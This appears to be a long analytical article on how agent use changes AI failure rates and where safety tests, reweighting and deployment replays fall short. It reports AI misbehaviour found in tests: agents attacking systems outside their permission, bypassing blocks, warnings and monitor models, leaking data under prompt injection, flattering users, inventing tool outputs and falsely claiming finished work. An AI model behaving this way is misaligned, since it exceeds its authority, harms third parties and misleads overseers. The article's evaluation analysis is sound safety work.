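OpenAI's next business study, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), reports that requests to the company's large reasoning models, which people typically use for harder and longer problems, rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April 20 and November 22. All requests per user rose 1.4-fold, so the large models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. This fits a move towards bigger tasks, but it doesn't measure delegation, because people can also send a quick question to a large model.

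The researchers also tested whether better benchmark scores predicted where use would grow. They grouped tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, into 19 departments and compared the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 with the change in each department's use of large models. The correlation was 0.34, which chance could easily produce with only 19 departments. Even if the correlation is real, it would explain only about 12% of the variation in how use changed. Developers therefore can't learn much from benchmark scores about what people will do with the next model.

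### Chat still has the users

OpenAI's own staff had largely moved from chat to delegated tasks at work, but most other users had not, despite what the token figures suggest. In the 28 days before June 11, more than 80% of organisational users and more than 99% of individual users did not open Codex. Five million weekly Codex users are about 0.5% of the more than one billion people who OpenAI said were using ChatGPT in August 2026. Consumer chat had also moved towards everyday questions, so its users were not turning to programming.

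Outside OpenAI, agents so far seem to have added to chat more than they have replaced it. A programmer may delegate a bug fix to an agent and later ask ChatGPT about a rash. Even a small group of agent users can cause a large share of the risk, because one agent session can include hundreds of actions, some in systems that other people depend on.

The split between Codex and ChatGPT is also only a rough measure of delegation, since many Codex turns use no outside tool and some ChatGPT turns do. OpenAI has since brought agent features to office workers under the name ChatGPT Work, which will make a count by product less useful. The number of actions per human message would be a better measure, and Anthropic already publishes it for Claude Code.

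No single percentage describes how far use had moved to agents by mid-2026. Across OpenAI's individual and organisational customers combined, Codex's share of output tokens must be between 16.5% and 63.3%, depending on how many tokens each group generates. Neither group includes API traffic.

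## How a change in use alters the rate of harmful behaviour

A model's failure rate among its users can rise even if the model doesn't change. This happens when it fails more often on one kind of request than on others, and people start to send more of that kind. The failure rate on a fixed safety test doesn't rise, because the test's prompts stay the same.

### Shares and rates

The overall failure rate is a sum over all kinds of use, in which each kind contributes its share of traffic times its own failure rate:

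R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Here s is the share of traffic from one kind of use, r is the failure rate for that kind, and the shares add up to 1. In an invented example, a model fails 2 times per 100,000 turns in chat and 40 times per 100,000 on agent tasks. The table applies the formula to two mixes of use, then changes the failure rates as well. All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

| | Chat | Agent tasks | Overall rate | Score on a chat-only test |
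|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 95% × 2 | 5% × 40 | 3.9 | 2 |
| New mix, same model | 70% × 2 | 30% × 40 | 13.4 | 2 |
| New mix, agent tasks fail more often | 70% × 2 | 30% × 60 | 19.4 | 2 |
| New mix, both rates halved | 70% × 1 | 30% × 20 | 6.7 | 1 |

Between the first two rows, the overall rate more than triples, although the model is the same. A test with the old 95/5 mix would miss this, as the chat-only test does, because it would give 3.9 both times. In the last row, the new model fails half as often at each kind of use and its test score has halved, yet its users meet 72% more failures per turn than they did before.

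The share must be measured in the same unit as the failure rate. In the invented week from the first section, agents received 3.4% of messages and generated 85% of output tokens. With the failure rates above, the share of messages gives an overall rate of 3.3 and the share of tokens gives 34. Only the share of messages is right for a rate per turn. The Codex figures of 16.5% for individuals and 63.3% for organisations are shares of tokens, so they don't fit this formula either.

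Some evidence suggests that a model's failure rates change while it is deployed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked weekly failure rates in ChatGPT traffic for several GPT-5 models. In the median failure category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though a change of model mattered more in the categories that varied most. A changing mix of uses could cause this drift, but so could OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions in the same period.

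### Separating the mix from the model's behaviour

In the third row of the table, the mix has changed and the model also fails more often on agent tasks, at 60 instead of 40. The overall rate has risen by 15.5, from 3.9 to 19.4. Changing only the mix raises the overall rate from 3.9 to 13.4, so the mix effect is 9.5. The remaining 6 is the within-use effect, the part due to a changed failure rate within one kind of use. It equals the 20 extra failures times agent tasks' 30% share of use.

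This split depends on the order of the steps. If the agent rate rises first, while agents are still 5% of traffic, the within-use effect is only 1 and the mix effect is 14.5. The difference of 5 arises only because the mix and the agent rate changed together, and an analyst has to decide how to assign it. Averaging the two orders gives 12 for the mix and 3.5 for the model's behaviour. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955. Anthropic's finding that two thirds of the gap in delegation came from people delegating more on the same task is the same type of split. Such a figure means little unless its publisher also gives the order or the averaging rule.

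An apparent within-use effect can also be a mix effect hidden by broad categories. Suppose agent tasks consist of repairing programs, where the model fails 20 times per 100,000 turns, and deploying them, where it fails 100 times. If three quarters of agent tasks are repairs, the overall agent rate is 40 per 100,000. If half are, it is 60. The model behaves as before on each task, but it would seem to have become worse to anyone tracking only "agent tasks". This is a realistic worry, since Claude Code sessions moved from fixing code towards operating software within seven months. Narrower categories would reveal the cause, but classifiers label narrow tasks much less consistently than broad ones.

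### Reweighting an old test

If a developer knows which kind of use each test item represents, they can update an old result without running a new test. They multiply each kind's failure rate by its share of current traffic and add the results. Equivalently, they can weight each item by its kind's share of current traffic divided by that kind's share of the test. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrites benchmark questions in different writing styles, uses this method because rewriting succeeds more often for some questions than for others. It sorts the original questions by difficulty into ten groups of similar size, then weights each group back to its original share.

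Reweighting is unreliable when the test contains few items of the kind that has grown. Suppose a test has 100,000 items, of which 100 are agent tasks, and that two chat items and no agent tasks fail. If agent tasks now make up 30% of traffic, the reweighted rate is 70% of 2 plus 30% of zero, or 1.4 per 100,000. The estimate has fallen from 2 to 1.4, but the real rate has risen to 13.4 if agent tasks fail 40 times per 100,000. Even a correctly run test would probably miss this, because 100 agent tasks have a 96% chance of all passing at that failure rate.

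If a test of 100 items produces no failures, it shows with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit for n independent trials with no events as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were 3%, all 100 items would pass only about one time in 20. For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation. Drug regulators use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups. If a trial has 10,000 patients but only 50 are over 80, and none of those 50 has a particular side effect, the trial can only put the risk for people over 80 below about 6%.

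A 3% failure rate on the agent items is 3,000 per 100,000, or 75 times the rate in the example. If agents account for 30% of use, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 900 per 100,000. The 99,900 chat items don't narrow this range. They are plenty for chat, though, since Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 3 per 100,000.

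The weights show the same problem. Each agent item has a weight of 300 (30% divided by 0.1%), while each chat item has a weight of 0.7. A single failure among the agent items would raise the estimate from 1.4 to about 300. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

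(Σw)² / Σw² = 100,000² / (100 × 300² + 99,900 × 0.7²) ≈ 1,100

The 100,000 items give about as much information as 1,100 equally weighted ones. Even that figure is too high, because the formula treats every item as equally informative about the total. The rule of three applied to 1,100 items would give an upper limit of about 270 per 100,000, but the agent items alone still allow a rate of nearly 900.

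Reweighting often shrinks the effective sample much less than this. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares how well language models judge their own certainty, 115 of 120 reweighted comparisons kept at least half of their effective sample, and the worst kept 14%. But reweighting can also remove nearly all of the sample. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reuses stored responses to estimate how well a model would do if it wrote N answers and kept the best. On a set of 3,973 mathematics problems, the effective sample shrank to roughly 25 problems when N was 256 and roughly 10 when N was 512.

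*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends also checking the largest single weight as a share of the total weight. In the invented test, 100 items are weighted equally, so this share is only 0.3%, which looks harmless. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of test items for each kind of use beside the score.

A developer can also deliberately include too many risky items in a test and use weights to correct for it afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. If half of the 100,000 items were agent tasks, each agent task would have a weight of 0.6 and the effective sample would be about 86,000. At 40 failures per 100,000 agent tasks, the test would contain about 20 agent failures, enough for a usable estimate. The developer has to know in advance which kind of use is risky, and weights cannot correct for a kind of use that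 has no items in the test.

The number of agent items a test needs depends on which failure rates it must tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should lower the odds of a higher failure rate against a lower one. By that formula, for rates of 40 and 20 per 100,000, 100 clean agent items lower the odds by only 2%. Halving the odds takes about 3,500 clean items, and cutting them to a tenth takes about 11,500. Rarer failures soon require an impractical number of items. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean items cannot halve the odds.

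Adding test items solves only the problem of sample size. Kaur also requires the test inputs to represent those the model receives in use. An agent task in an old test may involve editing one file, while a current user asks the model to deploy a whole program. Reweighting treats these tasks as interchangeable if they have the same label.

### One turn and one task

Published failure rates are usually given per 100,000 turns, but someone who delegates a task wants to know whether anything will go wrong during the task. A turn is any single response from the model, including those the agent's software requests automatically after each command. If a model fails with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 turns, a two-turn chat has a 0.002% chance of a failure, while a 200-turn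 agent task has about a 0.2% chance, or 1 in 500.

A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a night should expect two failures a night. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies volume by failure probability to estimate expected incidents from test results. It also finds that the estimate depends on what counts as a failure. One model it tested produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, which matters a great deal to some users but is hardly a safety problem for others.

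The turns of one task are rarely independent, since they share the same files, the same instructions and any earlier mistake. Suppose that one task in 100,000 goes wrong on all of its 200 turns and every other task goes well. The rate per turn is still 1 in 100,000, but the rate per task is also 1 in 100,000, rather than the roughly 1 in 500 it would be if turns were independent. The expected number of failed turns is the same in both cases, but the clustered failures affect far fewer people. If the average rate over the 200 turns is 1 in 100,000, the chance that a task has at least one failed turn can't exceed 0.2%, and clustering can only lower it.

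The greater danger is that the average rate is wrong because it was measured on short conversations. Williams and colleagues observe that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If the rate per turn were 1 in 100,000 for the first 100 turns and 5 in 100,000 for the next 100, the chance of harmful behaviour per task would be about 0.6%, three times the 0.2% estimated from the early turns alone.

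Some failures also result from several turns combined. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder because the task requires it, then 80 steps later make that folder public so that a colleague can open a different file. A grader who reads either step alone may find nothing wrong, and the measured rate per turn would then be zero however many such leaks occurred.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

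Even a test with the right mix can be too small to catch rare failures. One reason is that models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response nine times and a harmful one the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times, to imitate common benchmark practice, and could not tell prompts that fail occasionally from prompts that never fail. For example, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row.

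Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, based a forecasting method on this randomness. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. In most of their misuse experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. This let them measure chances far too small to observe by collecting responses.

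The forecast uses only the most dangerous prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹, or 10%. A developer who collected one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure.

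The researchers transform the probabilities so that this relationship becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They calculate the chance of at least one failure among n prompts as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula for a long task with a separate probability for each prompt. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

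The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 questions. In forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. These misses matter less than their size suggests, since they concern very small probabilities, and the method underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated it in 72%.

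The method did better in a more realistic experiment. The researchers collected at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 questions and counted those with useful instructions. The forecast for the worst question was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were close, but a choice between two written options may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

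Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. This holds in their experiments because they drew both from one pool of generated prompts. Their method therefore forecasts the effect of more use of the same kind. They did not study distribution shift, in which the inputs a model receives later differ from those it was tested on. They hope that past requests will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users may take up new uses as models improve. Williams and colleagues attach the same condition to their forecasts from replayed conversations, though the measured errors in those forecasts also have other causes.

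A change of mix amounts to a larger deployment if all the most dangerous prompts are agent tasks. If the agent share grows from 0.1% to 30%, a million requests include 300,000 agent tasks, as many as 300 million requests did before. A forecaster could allow for this by extending the line 300 times further. But Jones and colleagues tested such extensions over at most three orders of magnitude, and this step alone covers two and a half. The method also works only if the ten prompts that determine the line are agent tasks. In a test with 100 agent tasks among 100,000 prompts, those ten could all be chat prompts, and extending the line would then forecast the risk of more chat. Fitting a separate line to a good sample of each kind of use would be safer.

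Newer methods measure rare failures with less computation but still rely on the same assumption. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts sampling during generation towards partial responses that look likely to end in a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also estimates how often a model fails on a fixed input. Either method could give a more precise failure rate for a particular agent task, but usage data is still needed to find what share of traffic such tasks make up.

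Jones and colleagues also propose running their forecast continuously after release, using the prompts people send. This makes it less vulnerable to distribution shift, because it includes new kinds of request as they arrive. But a developer can't use these later forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

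## 2024–2026: safety tests built from hard real prompts and tool tasks

By mid-2025, OpenAI's models were scoring almost perfectly on the company's older safety tests, so the scores no longer showed which model was safer. Since then, test makers have taken prompts from real conversations that went badly, and have also given models tools and scored what the models did with them. These tests are harder than the 2023 sets and closer to current use. But test makers still choose difficult cases, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that 10% of users encounter a failure.

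### Prompts from conversations that went badly

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model and reports its safety tests. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), the new agent scored 1.000 in six of the eight categories of the standard test and at least 0.988 in the other two. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI described this test as relatively saturated and added a second, the Production Benchmarks, which uses conversations from its live products. Both tests cover several languages, but the conversations in the second usually run over many rounds.

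The new test showed differences that the old one did not. The agent and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were level on the standard test, but the agent did better in all 11 categories of the Production Benchmarks. On threatening harassment, for example, it scored 0.803 and o3 scored 0.672. In August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported the same pattern for two models that anyone can download. They came within a point or two of o4-mini on the standard test but tended to do significantly better on the Production Benchmarks.

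The new test also showed that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Researchers read the sexual exploitation responses and found that they broke the rules but were of low severity. The score could not show this because it counts every violation equally.

OpenAI's description of the test changed over the following months. In July and August 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data", which could suggest a random sample of traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The GPT-5.4 card of March 2026 reports the results under a better name, "Challenging Prompts".

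Choosing prompts that older models failed tends to favour newer models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail five of the same 100 prompts, with no overlap. On a test made up of the five prompts the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one 100%.

A fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's restrictions) probably shows this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI had used other models to write these prompts as attacks on its earlier models, and it says those models' low scores are expected. Part of Astra's improvement is probably real, since half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. But Sol's score does not mean that it helped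 with 94% of the dangerous biology requests it received from users.

Hard prompts are often borderline cases, where the grader is most likely to make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

Graders and rules also change. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores before comparing them with those of later models, because the graders had changed. OpenAI now warns readers not to compare scores across system cards. The Challenging Prompts are therefore a fixed safety test only within a single card, where OpenAI runs all the models on the same version.

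OpenAI has also added tests for long personal conversations. For Astra, it tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Another group of tests uses a simulated user who responds to what the model writes. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 for mental health, 0.981 for emotional reliance and 0.937 for self-harm in April 2026. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these scores don't measure how often real conversations go wrong either.

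### Tasks with tools

The first widely used test of harmful requests to agents was *AgentHarm* (October 2024). Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 harm categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 with variations. The agent has to carry out several steps with simulated tools. An invented example is looking up a bank's customers and sending each of them a false security warning.

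The researchers scored how much of the harmful task the agent completed, as well as whether it refused. Completion matters because a jailbreak can make a model comply but also make it less competent, which limits the damage. Leading models complied with many of the malicious requests without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreak templates from chatbots also worked on agents, which could still carry out the task competently.

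AgentHarm's prompts are written as if by people who intend harm. Most people who delegate work mean no harm, but an agent can still make a mistake or do more than they wanted. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it also tested the agent on ordinary work. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in all cases that involved completing a payment. OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher than 91% because the test had faults.

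Agents also read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, such as a line on a web page that tells the agent to send the user's address to a stranger. ChatGPT agent resisted 95% of the irrelevant instructions that testers placed in its visual browser. It resisted only 67% of the attacks designed to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for Operator o3, an earlier browsing agent.

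Some early tests were very small. OpenAI gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. With so few trials, the failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence.

Coding agents can also destroy other people's work. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which an agent works for a long time in a folder that a simulated user is also changing, then has to undo its own changes and keep the user's. GPT-5.5 undid its own changes perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, and preserved the user's work in 57%.

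### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built several new tests for Astra that measure whether an agent stays within its limits. The failure rates for Sol and Astra on some of these tests are below.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm in simulated office software, without rules on when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
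| Trying to get round a second model that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Giving in to planted instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The office tests cover email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task has a safe solution. Harm includes sending out data, deleting things and making purchases that nobody authorised.

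When OpenAI gave Sol standing written rules on when to ask the user first, its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. ChatGPT users get such rules by default, but developers who use the API can adapt them, so a score measured with the default rules may not hold for a company that has written its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute found an even stronger effect of wording. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), compared with 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute adds that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, which may have affected its behaviour.

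Astra resisted planted instructions much better than earlier models, but the size of the improvement depends on who designed the attacks. In OpenAI's own automated test, resistance to each attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about 18-fold. The last row of the table comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. It shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, based on 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tool tasks. That chance fell only about threefold. The two tests measure different things, since an attacker who can try 15 times needs to succeed only once. Gray Swan's figures are probably a better guide to attacks that the model hasn't met, because OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker of the same type that it uses in its own test.

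These tests saturate too. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything. On one of them, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks and GPT-5.4, about four months later, resisted 99.8%. The new tests are still changing. On September 22, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions. Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked command was 7.3% on the updated version, compared with 5% on the earlier one.

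### Which uses the tests cover

The main families of tests compare with real use as follows:

| Test family | Kind of use | Source of the cases | Turns and length | Tools | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard test | Chat | Requests for forbidden content | Short | None | Before mid-2025 |
| Challenging Prompts | Chat | Real conversations that earlier models handled badly | Many rounds | Not the focus | 2025 |
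| Mental health simulations | Long personal chats | Simulated users | Many rounds | None | By 2026 |
| AgentHarm | Deliberate misuse of agents | Researchers | One request, several steps | Simulated | 2024 |
| ChatGPT agent tests | Browsing and buying | Synthetic pages and attacks found by testers | Several steps | Browser | 2025 |
| Undoing changes | Coding | Long agent sessions | Long | Files and commands | 2026 |
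| Office software tests | Office work | Tasks designed to be ambiguous | Several steps | Email, browser, sales software | 2026 |
| Blocks and warnings | Professional work | Constructed situations | Starts just after the block | Work tools | 2026 |
| Gray Swan's attacks | Coding and computer use | Attacks collected in 2026 | Up to 15 attempts | Yes | 2026 |

Like the use of AI assistants, safety tests have moved from single messages to long conversations and then to tools, but some common uses still have few tests.

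The most obvious gap is everyday advice, ChatGPT's largest topic, although health advice is tested. Astra scored 58.3 out of 100, adjusted for length, on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions. OpenAI believes that the best models are approaching the limit of what this test can measure. None of the families in the table covers tutoring or how-to questions, which together made up nearly a fifth of messages in the 2025 study. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users reported an error, but this leaves out errors that users didn't notice, and a student learning a subject is badly placed to notice them.

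Automated API requests are another gap. The tests in the table check for a clear violation in a single conversation or task, so they would probably miss a slight bias across thousands of CV summaries.

The third gap is several agents working at once. About a third of individual Codex users run agents this way. OpenAI has started to test how agents respond to messages from agents that work for other people, but it says none of its measurements cover agents communicating with other agents of the same user in Codex, a behaviour it had noticed in internal testing.

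Long tasks also get less attention than the number of tool tests suggests. The tests of blocks and warnings begin just after the agent has met the obstacle, which makes them easy to run and compare. But they don't show whether an agent is more likely to bypass the obstacle after working for 40 minutes.

### Why a stress test should not copy traffic

These tests were never meant to resemble ordinary use, and the best argument for them is that they can find failures that a random sample of ordinary use would probably miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in ten million messages. A random sample of a million messages has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case, but at ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week, the failure would occur about 1,800 times a week. The only practical way to find it before release is to test the kinds of prompts likely to cause it. Williams and colleagues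 developed a method for testing on ordinary conversations, but they still consider stress tests crucial for such rare, severe failures.

Hard cases also give more information per prompt. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment rules on 17.8% of the Challenging Prompts in that category. OpenAI also replayed ordinary conversations with the new model and estimated that about 0.056% of turns broke those rules. At these rates, a developer would need around 560 challenging prompts or nearly 180,000 ordinary turns to collect 100 failures.

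Some dangerous situations are also rare in normal traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face while working on very difficult hacking exercises in a safety evaluation. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest exercises of the same kind and planted a vulnerable system outside the permitted target as a trap. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs. Few customers would give an agent such a task, so a sample of their requests would probably have missed this behaviour.

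Sol's result is strong evidence that the model will, under some conditions, attack systems it has no permission to touch, however unusual the exercises were. Astra's result of zero is weaker evidence of safety, because the test contains only two kinds of trap. OpenAI also cautions that a clean result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### Why the scores don't give a rate or a trend

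A stress test can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, Williams and colleagues report 13.7 violations per 100,000 turns for violence and 110.2 for sexual content, so a developer who relied on the test scores would have misjudged which problem was more common.

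No simple conversion factor can turn these test results into rates for normal traffic. For a test of gender bias in July 2025, OpenAI estimated that the prompts were about ten times as hard as normal traffic and divided the result by ten. For GPT-5.4, the factor would have to be about 60 for sexual content, 330 for harassment and 1,200 for violence. These factors would also have to change whenever the mix of use changed.

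The test scores are also a poor guide to whether a problem is growing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. Extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, although both models had a perfect score on the test. A few cases can move a rate as low as 0.1, so the size of that rise is uncertain. In 27 such comparisons, the test scores moved in the same direction as the real rates 16 times.

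A test of selected prompts sometimes tracks real use well. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response. The fast GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is a single comparison, and OpenAI could make it only after real users had started using the new model.

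## 2026: forecasting failure rates by replaying recent conversations

A developer can estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use by testing it on ordinary conversations before release. OpenAI's version of this method, Deployment Simulation, replays recent conversations that people had with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI introduced it in a June post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the details.

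The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did. But for GPT-5.4, the only model in the study whose forecasts OpenAI fixed before anyone had seen the outcomes, they were no more accurate overall than assuming failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

### The steps of a replay

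1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model, after software has removed account identifiers and personal details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply, in a copy of the product that includes tools such as a browser.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
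5. OpenAI adds any new kind to its list, fixes the instructions for its automatic graders, and counts the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders score the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

In the chickpea conversation from the first section, the random draw might pick the question about cumin. The new model would see the original request, the older model's recipe and the question, then write its own answer. Because the draw is random, the replays have the same mix of use as the traffic they come from, so nobody has to label kinds of use or reweight the results. OpenAI can also draw newer conversations for each release, so a replay isn't a fixed test.

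But a replay covers only one reply. The new model didn't write the recipe that prompted the question about cumin, and nobody responds to its answer, so a replay may miss faults that build up over a long exchange with one user. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Multiplicative error

Williams and colleagues judge a forecast by its multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

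Measuring forecast error as a factor suits failures that differ widely in frequency. Being wrong by 5 per 100,000 hardly matters for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000, but it is a large mistake for one that occurs twice. A ratio with zero in it has no useful value, so the researchers add half a failure to every count. No failures in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. For rare failures, a large factor can also be due to chance. Two samples of identical traffic could easily contain three cases and six, which differ by a factor of two.

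### Four releases and 20 kinds of failure

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual content or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done. GPT-5 graded all the replies. For those nine, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, because the final text may not show that the model knew a claim was false.

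Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses scores on Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the 20 categories. For each of the nine, the researchers fitted a line to the test scores and real failure rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score.

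### The direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts cover nine categories, which over three changes of model gives the 27 comparisons from the previous section. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13. Challenging Prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly, did so in seven.

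For example, the replays predicted 14.3 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. In real use, the rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The predicted direction of change was wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the replays predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

The comparison is a little unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of their six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict whether failures would rise or fall, and the researchers counted this as wrong. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Still, missing the extremism cases is a weakness, since extremist replies became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4.

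When the real change was smaller than 1.5, the replays were right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. Random guessing would be right in about seven, so neither method is much use for forecasting small changes.

Most of this evidence is also retrospective. Nine of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already released when it ran the replays. A forum post by Williams and colleagues reads as if the 12-out-of-13 result came from GPT-5.4 alone. For that model, the replays were right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

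### The rates for GPT-5.4

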